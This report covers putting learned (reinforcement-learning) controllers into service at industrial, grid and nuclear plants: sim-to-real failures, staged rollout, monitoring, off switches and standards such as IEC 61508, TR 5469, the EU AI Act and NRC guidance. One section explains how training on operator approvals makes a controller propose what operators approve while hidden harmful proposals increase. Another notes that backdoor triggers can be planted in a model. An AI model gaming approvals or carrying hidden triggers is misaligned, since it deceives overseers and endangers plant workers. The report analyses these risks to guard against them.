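Any such bound covers only conditions that occurred during the trial. If the column loses cooling water once every five years on average, a six-month trial has a 90% chance of not including a loss. Engineers have to test the controller's response to such upsets in a simulator, and the result can't be more accurate than the simulator.

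### When the simulator picks the wrong controller

A simulator can seem accurate and still make the wrong controller look better. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes an RL controller for the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt, Germany. The controller ran a boiler, a heat store and two gas-fired units that produce heat and electricity. Over a two-day check, the simulator's totals were within 6% of the measured ones for electricity and 5% for gas.

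| | Rules, simulated | RL, simulated | Rules, live | RL, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of run | 90 days | 90 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Supply temperature below target (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |

In simulation, the RL controller was 18% cheaper than the existing rules. On the real network it was 4% more expensive, and the supply temperature fell more than three times as far below target. Three days is a short trial, and the live runs started with different amounts of stored heat, so the small difference in cost may be due to chance. The temperature result is more worrying because the network's main purpose is to supply heat.

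There had been warning signs. When engineers fitted the simulator to real data, several constants ended up at the edge of their permitted range, which suggests they were compensating for something missing from the model. In simulation, the controller also constantly switched between charging and discharging the heat store and never used the second generating unit. An engineering review should treat odd behaviour like this as a fault until someone can explain it.

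As a simple safeguard, the network switched to the old rules if the storage temperature left its permitted range, and switched back to the RL controller once the temperature returned to that range. Automatic resumption may be acceptable for warm water in a research factory. In a chemical plant, a person should decide when to resume, because a controller that has pushed the process out of range once may do so again.

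Such disappointments seem to be common. Bloor and colleagues, in their survey, found a persistent gap between success in simulation and use in industry.

### Other routes into service

Google also began with advice, but moved on because following it took operators too much work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a 2016 system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre operators. The operators learned some good practices from it, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but asked whether they could have the savings without the manual work.

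By 2018 Google's system was sending settings directly to the equipment every five minutes. It discarded low-confidence actions and checked the rest against limits that operators had set. The local control system then checked them again. Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the older rules would take over smoothly. At first, Google also kept the system within a narrower range than necessary and accepted smaller savings.

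The system's energy savings rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao credit the growing training data, but those months also included a winter, when cooling is easier. It is also unclear whether the system used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count it because no public primary source rules out predictive control.

Google's experience suggests that an advisory stage should have a planned end. If a controller proposes a setting every five minutes, operators who must enter each one will eventually stop reading them carefully. The plant should then move to closed-loop control, reduce the number of proposals or stop using the controller.

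Some plants may want to keep the controller as an adviser. Evonik uses a system called COMPAS at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium to help operators separate 1-butene from similar hydrocarbons. Engineers simulated more than a million operating states and trained fast neural networks on the results, so the system can recommend an efficient operating point within seconds. The operator still makes the final decision. Evonik says steam use per tonne fell by about 6% in the first applications. This figure can't be compared directly with ENEOS Materials' 40%, because the starting points were different, but it shows that a plant can save energy without closing the loop.

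Yokogawa's project with the Saudi oil company Aramco went further than the butadiene column. At the Fadhili gas plant, several RL controllers together run the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. A liquid called an amine absorbs the gases, and steam then drives them out so that the plant can reuse the amine. Oilfield Technology's *Aramco and Yokogawa achieve a major milestone*, which reprints the company's announcement, describes three phases that each brought more of the unit under the controllers. Yokogawa first trained and evaluated the controllers in a simulator, then connected them through the existing control system to keep its safety functions.

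In early results, the plant used 10 to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, and needed far less manual intervention, but Aramco was still evaluating the system. Yokogawa says controllers of this type can handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent", so a buyer should ask which situations and test the controller in them.

In 2026, researchers in Idaho used an automatic controller to adjust the power of PUR-1, a low-power research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. Only part of the controller was learned. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) reports that the team first used an ordinary digital control loop, then added a reinforcement learning model running in simulation software. The system moved an auxiliary control rod to smooth small fluctuations in power, and the reactor's safety systems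 could overrule it throughout.

Starting with the ordinary loop was sensible because it let the team test the remote connection before adding a black-box controller. The team had already demonstrated a digital model of the reactor in 2023 and secure communications in 2025. But the test involved a narrow task on a very small reactor, so it provides little evidence about whether a learned controller could run a power station. The commands depended on computers in Idaho and a cloud service in Virginia. Operators of any plant with a similar setup have to decide what the equipment should do when the connection drops.

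### Gates between the stages

Before each stage begins, engineers should write down the conditions for moving to the next one, because a team that has spent a year on a controller will be tempted to explain away a bad result. Someone outside the project should decide whether the controller has met those conditions. The table includes a stage of silent running, in which the controller receives live data and logs its proposals but nobody acts on them.

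| Next stage | What the plant needs first | Reason to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Simulator tests with equipment faults, bad sensors and unfamiliar conditions; an explanation for every odd habit | Live proposals look unlike those in the simulator |
| Advice | A comparison of several weeks of proposals with what operators actually did | Operators refuse many proposals for good reasons |
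| Closed loop with an operator watching | A replay of every refused proposal; limits and an off switch that engineers have tested on the real equipment | A harmful action, or frequent corrections by the limits |
| Normal closed-loop service | Results across the feeds, production rates and seasons in which the controller will run; crews who can take over | Drift, a change to the plant or retraining |

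Silent running takes little effort, but the controller's proposals become less realistic over time. If the controller proposes opening a valve and the operator leaves it closed, the column moves to a state the controller would have avoided. Engineers should therefore judge each proposal from the state in which the controller made it, rather than add up the savings a month of proposals might have brought.

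Plants are most likely to rush the last gate, because by then the controller is already saving money. A plant could at first run the controller in closed loop only on day shifts or at normal production rates, then widen the range as evidence arrives. Google similarly started with narrow limits.

### What to watch

In the advisory stage, the obvious measure to track is the share of proposals that operators accept. A controller that makes one proposal every 15 minutes makes 672 a week. If operators normally accept 90%, chance alone would move the weekly share by only about one percentage point, so a drop to 85% would deserve investigation. Real weeks vary more, because one difficult day can produce a string of refusals, so engineers should set the threshold for investigation from the plant's own records.

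A rise in acceptance, say from 90% to 99%, is harder to interpret because the controller may have improved or the operators may have stopped checking. Planted errors can help engineers distinguish the two. Engineers should also break the figure down by operating condition, because an overall rate of 95% could hide a rate of 40% during start-up.

In closed loop, operators no longer approve each setting, so plant staff have to count other events, such as manual takeovers, fallbacks to the old control, and changes the rule-based limits make to the controller's settings. Those changes matter because a controller may depend on constant correction by the limits to keep the plant within range.

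Performance can also decline too slowly for anyone to notice. A cumulative sum adds up small daily excesses:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - \mu - k),$$

where $x_t$ is the day's steam use per tonne, $\mu$ is the normal value and $k$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. Suppose steam use averages 1.00 and varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.03. With $k$ at 0.015 and an alarm when $S$ reaches 0.15, a lasting rise to 1.03 would set off the alarm after about 10 days on average. If the days are independent, false alarms would come roughly once every two and a half years.

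Engineers can't tell from the alarm whether the controller or the column has got worse. Fouled equipment would increase steam use whether the controller or an operator was running the column. Running it manually for a shift can help them find out which has got worse, and it gives the operators practice.

### Plant changes and retraining

Industrial systems usually change after the controller is trained. Lademann and colleagues mention gradual wear, new equipment and changes in energy prices, any of which may require engineers to update the simulator and retrain the controller. When they retrain it, they may also have to search again for good training settings, such as the discount factor.

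The plant's ordinary procedure for approving changes should therefore include checking whether a change affects the learned controller. Replacing a valve with an identical one may need only a short check. A larger valve changes the effect of every valve setting, so the controller should go back to giving advice, or at least to silent running. Software changes also need checking, because if someone rescales a flow meter from cubic metres to litres, the controller will receive a number a thousand times too large.

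Retraining a controller can change its behaviour in conditions unrelated to the reason for retraining, so the earlier version's service record doesn't carry over to the new one. Four years of service count as a four-year trial only if the controller stayed the same throughout. If it is retrained every year, the current version never has more than a year of evidence.

Engineers can shorten the new trial by running the old and new versions on the same data and studying where they disagree. If they differ noticeably in 300 of 17,000 proposals, an engineer can replay those 300 in the simulator. Comparing them won't reveal mistakes they share, so the new version should also pass a fixed set of fault tests that never appear in its training.

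### The trap of learning from approvals

A controller trained on operators' approvals and refusals, and rewarded for each approval, learns to propose what operators are likely to approve, even when another action would work better. In the formaldehyde example, the procedure gives a flow of 5, but the best value at the moment is 5.6. Suppose operators approve 5 in 95% of cases because it is familiar, and 5.6 in 80%. Training on approvals will push the controller toward 5, even though 5.6 holds the pressure better.

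Errors that operators can't see are more dangerous. In the earlier case, 10 of every 10,000 proposals are harmful. Seven are easy to spot, and a faulty sensor hides the other three. Operators wrongly approve 10% of the easy ones and 60% of the hidden ones, so on average 2.5 get through. Suppose retraining on approvals eliminates the easy ones, which operators usually refused, and doubles the hidden ones to six, because operators usually approved them. An average of 3.6 then get through, 44% more than before. But operators have fewer reasons to refuse, so the acceptance rate rises and the controller appears to have improved.

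If operators approve proposals mainly because they have come to trust the controller, training on those approvals can also reinforce its existing behaviour, whether or not the proposals were right.

Two papers on power grids suggest ways to limit the problem. *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration for Real-Time Optimal Power Flow* (2026) uses a language model to comment on a grid controller's behaviour during training. The paper warns that corrupted feedback can systematically steer the controller away from its intended behaviour. In its design, experts can inspect and correct the comments before they have a lasting effect, and the comments only supplement a reward based on the grid's physics. Experts can correct only the errors they recognise, so the physical reward is the more important protection.

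Akter and Nazaripouya (2026), in *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation*, trained a controller on rejected actions. Before each action, a power-flow calculation predicted the voltages in a small simulated network. If any would be more than 5% from normal, the program rejected the action and looked for a better one by switching capacitors or adjusting batteries. The controller then learned from both actions, with the rewards arranged so that

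$$r_{\text{rejected}} \le r_{\text{corrected}} - \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is a fixed minimum gap.

A program that imitates an operator makes the corrections, although the paper calls this human guidance. Using a program also lets the method avoid the trap, because an action counts as bad only if the calculation predicts a bad voltage. The results therefore don't show how well a controller would learn from real operators, who get tired, follow habits and read faulty meters.

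Akter and Nazaripouya tested the trained controller with the corrections switched off. It caused no voltage violations in 50 runs of 24 steps, whereas a similar controller trained without corrections had 0.41% of its voltages outside the limits. Even if the 1,200 steps were independent, finding no violations would be consistent with a violation rate of up to 0.25% of steps, and the test used only one small network. A plant should run the same kind of test in a simulator, because a controller that has always worked behind a filter may have avoided violations because the filter corrected its actions.

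Operators' refusals are still useful leads. If an operator turns down 5.6, an engineer can ask why, replay both choices in the simulator and compare the results with what the plant did next. The training data should then include the outcome, and the operator's click should be recorded separately. If the reason was something the controller couldn't observe, such as a sticking valve, the plant may need a new sensor or a repair, and retraining wouldn't help.

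### Switching it off

Engineers should take as much care over the off switch as over the controller. It should work automatically as well as at the press of a button. For instance, the controller can send the DCS a signal every few seconds, and the DCS can return to the older control if the signal stops. Engineers should test this on the live plant in calm conditions, including by unplugging the controller's network connection.

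The plant also has to maintain the fallback for the learned controller. A PID loop that nobody has used for four years may still be tuned for equipment the plant has since replaced. Where the fallback is manual control, as on the butadiene column, it depends on the operators, some of whom may have joined after the controller was installed.

Regular manual shifts would keep that fallback working and use little extra steam. If the learned controller uses 40% less steam than people do, people use about 67% more than it does, so one 12-hour manual shift a month would raise the month's steam use by only about 1%. Giving each of five crews one shift a month would raise it by about 5%, or the plant could rotate the crews and do part of the practice in a simulator. The shifts would also show whether any crew can run the column by hand safely for 12 hours, so the plant should hold them on quiet days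 with the controller ready to resume.

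## What standards, laws and regulators require

The evidence a plant must provide for a learned controller depends mainly on whether the plant relies on the controller for safety. If an independent interlock protects the vessel whatever the controller does, existing standards give the plant a workable way to put the controller into service. If the protection includes the controller, or an operator who follows its advice, the plant must show how rarely that protection fails, and engineers have no accepted way to show this for a neural network.

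Few binding rules mention learned controllers, and most of the documents that deal with AI are either voluntary or not yet in force.

| Rule or guidance | Force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 | Standards that regulators often treat as good practice | In use |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical report, with no requirements | Published in 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Technical specification | Still a committee draft according to an October 2026 paper |
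| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Law | Apply from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| US, UK and Canadian nuclear regulators' joint paper | Principles | Published in 2024 |
| Guidance on AI in operational technology | Advice | Published in December 2025 |

### What a safety function has to prove

IEC 61508 is the basic international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 covers the process industry, as *AI at work* (2021) explains. In the procedure outlined in *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024), engineers identify situations that could kill or injure people and assess the risk of each. Where the danger is high, they use further methods to prevent systematic errors and calculate whether the probability of random faults stays below a maximum.

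Almost everything that can go wrong with a trained network is a systematic error, a design mistake that recurs whenever the same conditions do, rather than a random fault such as a worn-out relay. For example, no component had failed when the *PC-Gym* controller overreacted to feed at 375 K, so a calculation of random faults would have covered the computer but missed the problem.

To prevent systematic errors, engineers usually trace each safety requirement to a part of the program, then review and test that part. In an interlock, a few lines of logic implement "close the feed valve above 350 K", but a neural network has no such lines. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults in functions rated SIL 2 or higher and gives no method for approving a learned policy.

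Testing can't easily fill the gap. A SIL 2 function has to work at least 99 times out of 100, and showing this with 95% confidence takes 299 independent successes in a row. If the plant needs the function once a year, that means 299 years of service. A simulator could produce 299 upsets in a day, but the quality of the evidence would depend on how accurately the simulator represents the plant.

*Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019), a literature review, found that most of the activities IEC 61508 requires, such as module testing, still made sense for neural networks. But it found no strong connection between the standard and the methods researchers had developed for checking networks, and some of those methods worked only for particular types of network.

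IEC 61511 sets looser requirements for a controller that isn't part of the protection. A plant may run its process with a control system that has no SIL, but it may not assume that the system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years). Supporting even that rate from operation alone would take about 34 years without a dangerous failure, by the earlier formula for clean trials.

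When choosing the interlock, engineers should assume that the controller will sometimes push the plant toward a limit. If the interlock fails one time in 100 and the controller causes a dangerous upset once in 11 years, an accident follows about once in 1,100 years. With the same interlock, a controller that causes a dangerous upset every year leads to an accident once in 100 years.

### Sorting AI by use and by how well engineers can verify it

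ISO/IEC TR 5469 deals with AI in and around safety functions. It sorts a system by its usage level and by its technology class. In plain terms, the usage levels are:

| Level | Where the AI is |
|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, where it can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | In the safety system, but unable to make decisions automatically |
| B1, B2 | In the tools that engineers use to develop the safety system |
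| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated well enough not to affect it |

Engineers can use existing safety standards to develop and review a class I system fully, a class II system only partly, and a class III system not at all. An influence diagram with a few dozen readable tables might qualify as class I. A TD3 actor, whose rule nobody can read, is class II at best.

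*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) applies the scheme to decision support. The system it describes forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship refuels, so that operators can act before the gas reaches a flammable concentration. In tests on data from an open-ended channel rather than a ship, the system's average error in concentration was about 0.018, close to the sensors' precision of 0.01. Flehmig and colleagues place the system at level D because a conventional emergency shutdown works independently of it.

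Level D is reasonable as long as nobody relies on the operators' early response for safety. If the port's safety calculation included credit for that response, the forecast would affect a safety layer and level D would no longer fit. The forecast and the shutdown can also use the same sensors, so one faulty reading could both mislead the operators and disable the shutdown.

By the same reasoning, advice from a learned controller belongs at level D only if no safety calculation depends on the operator who receives it. If the operator's response to an alarm counts as a protection layer, the advice can speed up or spoil that response, so it belongs at level C. If the operator can't respond correctly without the advice, the adviser is part of the safety function and belongs at level A2.

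A validation checker that only warns is at level C or D. One that the plant relies on to catch mistakes is at A2, and one that blocks commands as a safety measure is at A1. A controller in closed loop below an independent interlock is normally at C, because bad settings from it make the plant need the interlock more often. A controller that acts after an operator confirms is also at C while it runs. Using a controller for training doesn't fit the scheme well, though it can change how reliably a crew responds to alarms.

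The technical report also suggests three ways to build a safer system around the AI. Engineers can add a conventional backup, restrict the AI to a safe set of actions, or run several models and compare their outputs. The formaldehyde adviser is an example of the second method, since its influence diagram limits the RL agent's proposals.

Flehmig and colleagues call the report an initial guide that leaves gaps without recommendations. A technical report isn't meant to set requirements, though, and sorting systems by use at least lets a plant put a black-box system at level D today instead of waiting for a way to verify it. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is supposed to supply the requirements. Drafts can change, so a plant should check the specification's current stage in ISO's catalogue before writing it into a contract.

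### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Its Annex III includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, so a controller at a power station or on a grid could be high-risk. Annex III doesn't list formaldehyde plants, but a controller at one could still be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws in Annex I, such as those on pressure equipment, and that product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body.

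The 2024 text defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. For critical infrastructure, an accompanying recital describes safety components more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function. A learned checker that warns of overpressure fits both descriptions. A controller that runs a boiler is harder to classify, because the boiler can't run without it but a controller failure could be dangerous. An independent interlock strengthens the case that the controller isn't a safety component, and plant managers should record that argument before buying the system.

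A system on the Annex III list can also be exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for a human assessment. A program that finds the right page of a manual might qualify, but one that recommends valve settings probably wouldn't, because its purpose is to influence what the operator does.

The Act doesn't ban fully automated operation, as *Resilience Meets Autonomy* notes. Article 14 instead requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can:

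- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state.

Operators need to know a network's limits, for instance that engineers trained it on feed temperatures between 330 and 370 K, but they don't have to be able to read its weights. Stopping the controller safely requires a working fallback, because the reactor keeps running when the controller stops. The stop button therefore needs more thought than one on a machine tool.

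The duty on over-reliance is the easiest to meet formally, because a provider could put a warning in the manual. But in Bahner and colleagues' experiment, most students who had only received a warning still overlooked the first fault the aid missed. Plant managers who want the duty to have an effect should also give operators practice with wrong advice.

The plant, as the "deployer", must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. It must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system. A plant that builds its own controller and puts it into service also becomes the provider and takes on the design and documentation duties.

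These rules were due to apply to Annex III systems in August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 put it into law. The rules now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Mills (2026) writes in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the delay leaves the duties on human oversight unchanged.

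The delay happened mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and published the first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, in October 2026. The others are still in development, including any that would turn Article 14 into requirements an engineer can test.

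Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic, that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendment only delays those demands. But the delay solves a real problem, because a provider can't sensibly test a product against standards that don't exist. A plant that orders a controller now will probably still be running it in December 2027, so it should write the Article 14 functions into the contract. Those functions would be useful even if the law changed again.

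### What nuclear regulators accept

In 2024 the nuclear regulators of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They recommend judging an AI system by its autonomy and the consequences of its failure. Because the failure probability of an AI system is hard to quantify, they favour established nuclear principles such as separation, diversity and several layers of defence.

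The paper gives a station principles but no threshold for meeting them. One engineer could take "adequate separation" to mean a separate network, while another could take it to require separate sensors as well. A fixed numerical limit might be worse at this stage, because nobody knows how to measure the quantity it would limit. A station should agree with its regulator on what evidence a particular system will need before building it.

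The NRC's strategic plan for AI for 2023 to 2027 uses level 0 for no AI and describes levels of autonomy above it. The right-hand column shows where the uses of a learned controller would fall.

| Level | Who decides | Likely uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1, insight | A person, with help that doesn't affect plant safety or control | Document search, most training |
| 2, collaboration | A person, who vets recommendations and carries them out | Advice and validation |
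| 3, operation | The machine, under human supervision | Control after confirmation, closed loop with an operator watching |
| 4, fully autonomous | The machine, without human intervention | Unattended closed loop |

The NRC devised the levels to prepare its staff for applications, and assigning a system a level doesn't license it. In 2024, a contractor reviewed existing guidance for the NRC to find where it might not fit AI. One of the gaps it found was that some guidance implicitly assumes a person carries out an action.

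In US nuclear power stations, older binding rules allow only licensed operators to manipulate controls that directly affect the reactor's power. Other equipment that could affect its power may be operated only with a licensed operator's knowledge and consent. The rules allow ordinary automation, such as a system that moves control rods once an operator has switched it on.

A nuclear plant must get the NRC's approval before any change that could make safety equipment malfunction with a result the plant's safety analysis hasn't covered. This is a further obstacle for learned controllers, because engineers can list the ways a PID loop might fail but would find it much harder to show that they had a complete list for a black box.

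*Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) describes an experiment on Purdue's research reactor as the first remote, automatic adjustment of a US reactor's power in real time. The experiment doesn't remove this obstacle for a power station, which must satisfy a much larger safety analysis.

### The assistants already in US nuclear stations

Most US nuclear stations have accepted some form of AI for paperwork. Companies have offered AI to nearly all of the 94 US reactors this year, according to Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), which quotes a report in IEEE Spectrum. One product is NIVA, a virtual assistant that Atomic Canyon launched in August 2026 after a pilot at stations run by Constellation Energy. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the research institute EPRI and the Nuclear Energy Institute helped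 develop NIVA, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). Nuclearn, a competitor, has more than 65 US partners.

Staff use Nuclearn's products to search large collections of documents, prepare government filings and find how a station previously solved a similar problem. Atomic Canyon began by downloading 53 million pages of public NRC records to train its model. Both companies' language models provide information to people and are not involved in plant operations. Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, doesn't expect AI to make operating decisions even in the long term, because of regulation and risk, according to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026).

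The boundary is less clear in a control room than in an office. If an engineer asks an assistant how the station repaired a pump in 2015, a wrong answer wastes an afternoon. If an operator asks during an upset which procedure applies, the assistant is providing decision support, as Hsieh's fault-diagnosis system does. Because the software is the same in both cases, a station should approve assistants by task and location, and treat any use during live operation as advice that needs the tests described earlier.

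Using AI in simulators raises fewer regulatory difficulties. Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reports that Nuclearn and GSE Solutions are adding AI to theirs. The station still has to show that its crews meet the ordinary training and licensing requirements, so it can't drop the unaided tests.

### Guidance on AI in industrial control

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, such as a distributed control system (DCS). The agencies advise owners to understand the AI, decide whether it suits the job, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes.

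The agencies say that people remain responsible for safety and that large language models shouldn't make safety decisions. They advise owners to make sure that the AI can fail without stopping critical operations, and that staff can bypass it and return to conventional or manual control. The guidance isn't law, but an insurer or an accident investigator might well ask why a plant had ignored it.

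Manual fallback may be less dependable than it sounds. An industry report summarised in The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) cites a survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. The figure overstates the difficulty for a plant that loses only its learned controller, since the plant usually still has its PID loops, but an attack that disables the whole DCS removes those loops too.

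Approval by an operator also gives little protection against tampering. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* warns that attackers can plant a hidden trigger in a model, which then behaves normally until the trigger appears. Such a model could pass a six-month trial without making a harmful proposal. An attacker who altered the sensor readings could mislead both the controller and the person approving its proposals. The best protection is an interlock that has its own sensors and that no one can reach from the controller's network.

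The guidance is of little use for AI that managers don't know about. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed 32 leaders at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations. Only one organisation reported no unapproved AI use, which it attributed to blocking the tools early. The leaders reported no safety-critical use, though they may not know what happens on a night shift. Control-room rules should cover an operator who photographs an alarm list and asks a public chatbot what to do. Providing an approved tool may reduce unapproved use, but Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found that it continued after organisations introduced approved tools.

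In North America, mandatory reliability standards require certified people in the real-time operating positions of power grids, so a learned controller may advise a grid operator but can't replace one.

### Whether a human approval changes the class

Suppose the controller proposes a nitrogen flow of 5.6 for the methanol tank. The operator could type it in, the operator could press "approve" and let the controller set it, or the controller could set it on its own. The frameworks treat these three cases differently. The NRC row covers the same equipment in a hypothetical nuclear station.

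| Framework | Operator types it in | Operator approves it | Controller acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 | Depends on whether safety relies on it | The same | The same |
| TR 5469, inside the safety function | A2 | A2 | A1 |
| TR 5469, outside the safety function | C or D | C or D | C or D |
| AI Act | High-risk if it is a safety component, with some exemptions | The same | The same |
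| NRC levels | 2 | Between 2 and 3 | 3 or 4 |

IEC 61508 can still apply to a system when a person is involved. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) lists decision-support tools whose errors may affect safety among the systems the standard can cover. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but that oversight doesn't remove a system from the high-risk class. The NRC's levels measure autonomy, so they change with the person's role.

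*Resilience Meets Autonomy* recommends requiring human approval for high-consequence work, such as restoring service after a failure. It argues that requiring approval makes a person part of the decision, whereas a supervisor who can only override the system may step in after the harm has started. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues, however, that a human in the loop is no longer a useful safeguard when they treat the AI's suggestion as a decision that can't be challenged.

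Both arguments are sound, and the disagreement is mostly about what the classification is for. Regulators use an autonomy level to decide whose action to examine, and requiring operator approval properly changes that decision. A safety calculation depends on the probability that a harmful setting reaches the valve, which approval changes only as much as the operator's measured performance supports. A manager should therefore classify the system as if the operator approved every recommended setting, then claim credit for the approval step separately.

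### What to have ready for each role

| Role | If no safety calculation relies on it | If one does |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Lessons that an instructor has checked, and unaided test results | Proof that crews still respond as reliably as the calculation assumes |
| Advice to the operator | Proof that it can't affect interlocks or hide alarms | Response times and miss rates with the advice running, and a rating for the whole function |
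| Advice to the supervisor | The same, plus a record of who decides | The same, with time for the conversation |
| Validation | An override that works when the checker has failed | Catch rates on planted errors, and a conventional interlock for anything it would have to block |
| Control after confirmation | Tested limits, stop button and handback, and an interlock suited to the controller's failures | A conventional safety function in its place |

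At US chemical plants covered by the federal process-safety rule, management-of-change requirements apply today to a learned adviser that changes how operators run the process, although the rule doesn't mention AI. Before installing the controller, the plant must record the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long the change will last and who authorised it. The plant must also inform and train the affected operators before start-up.
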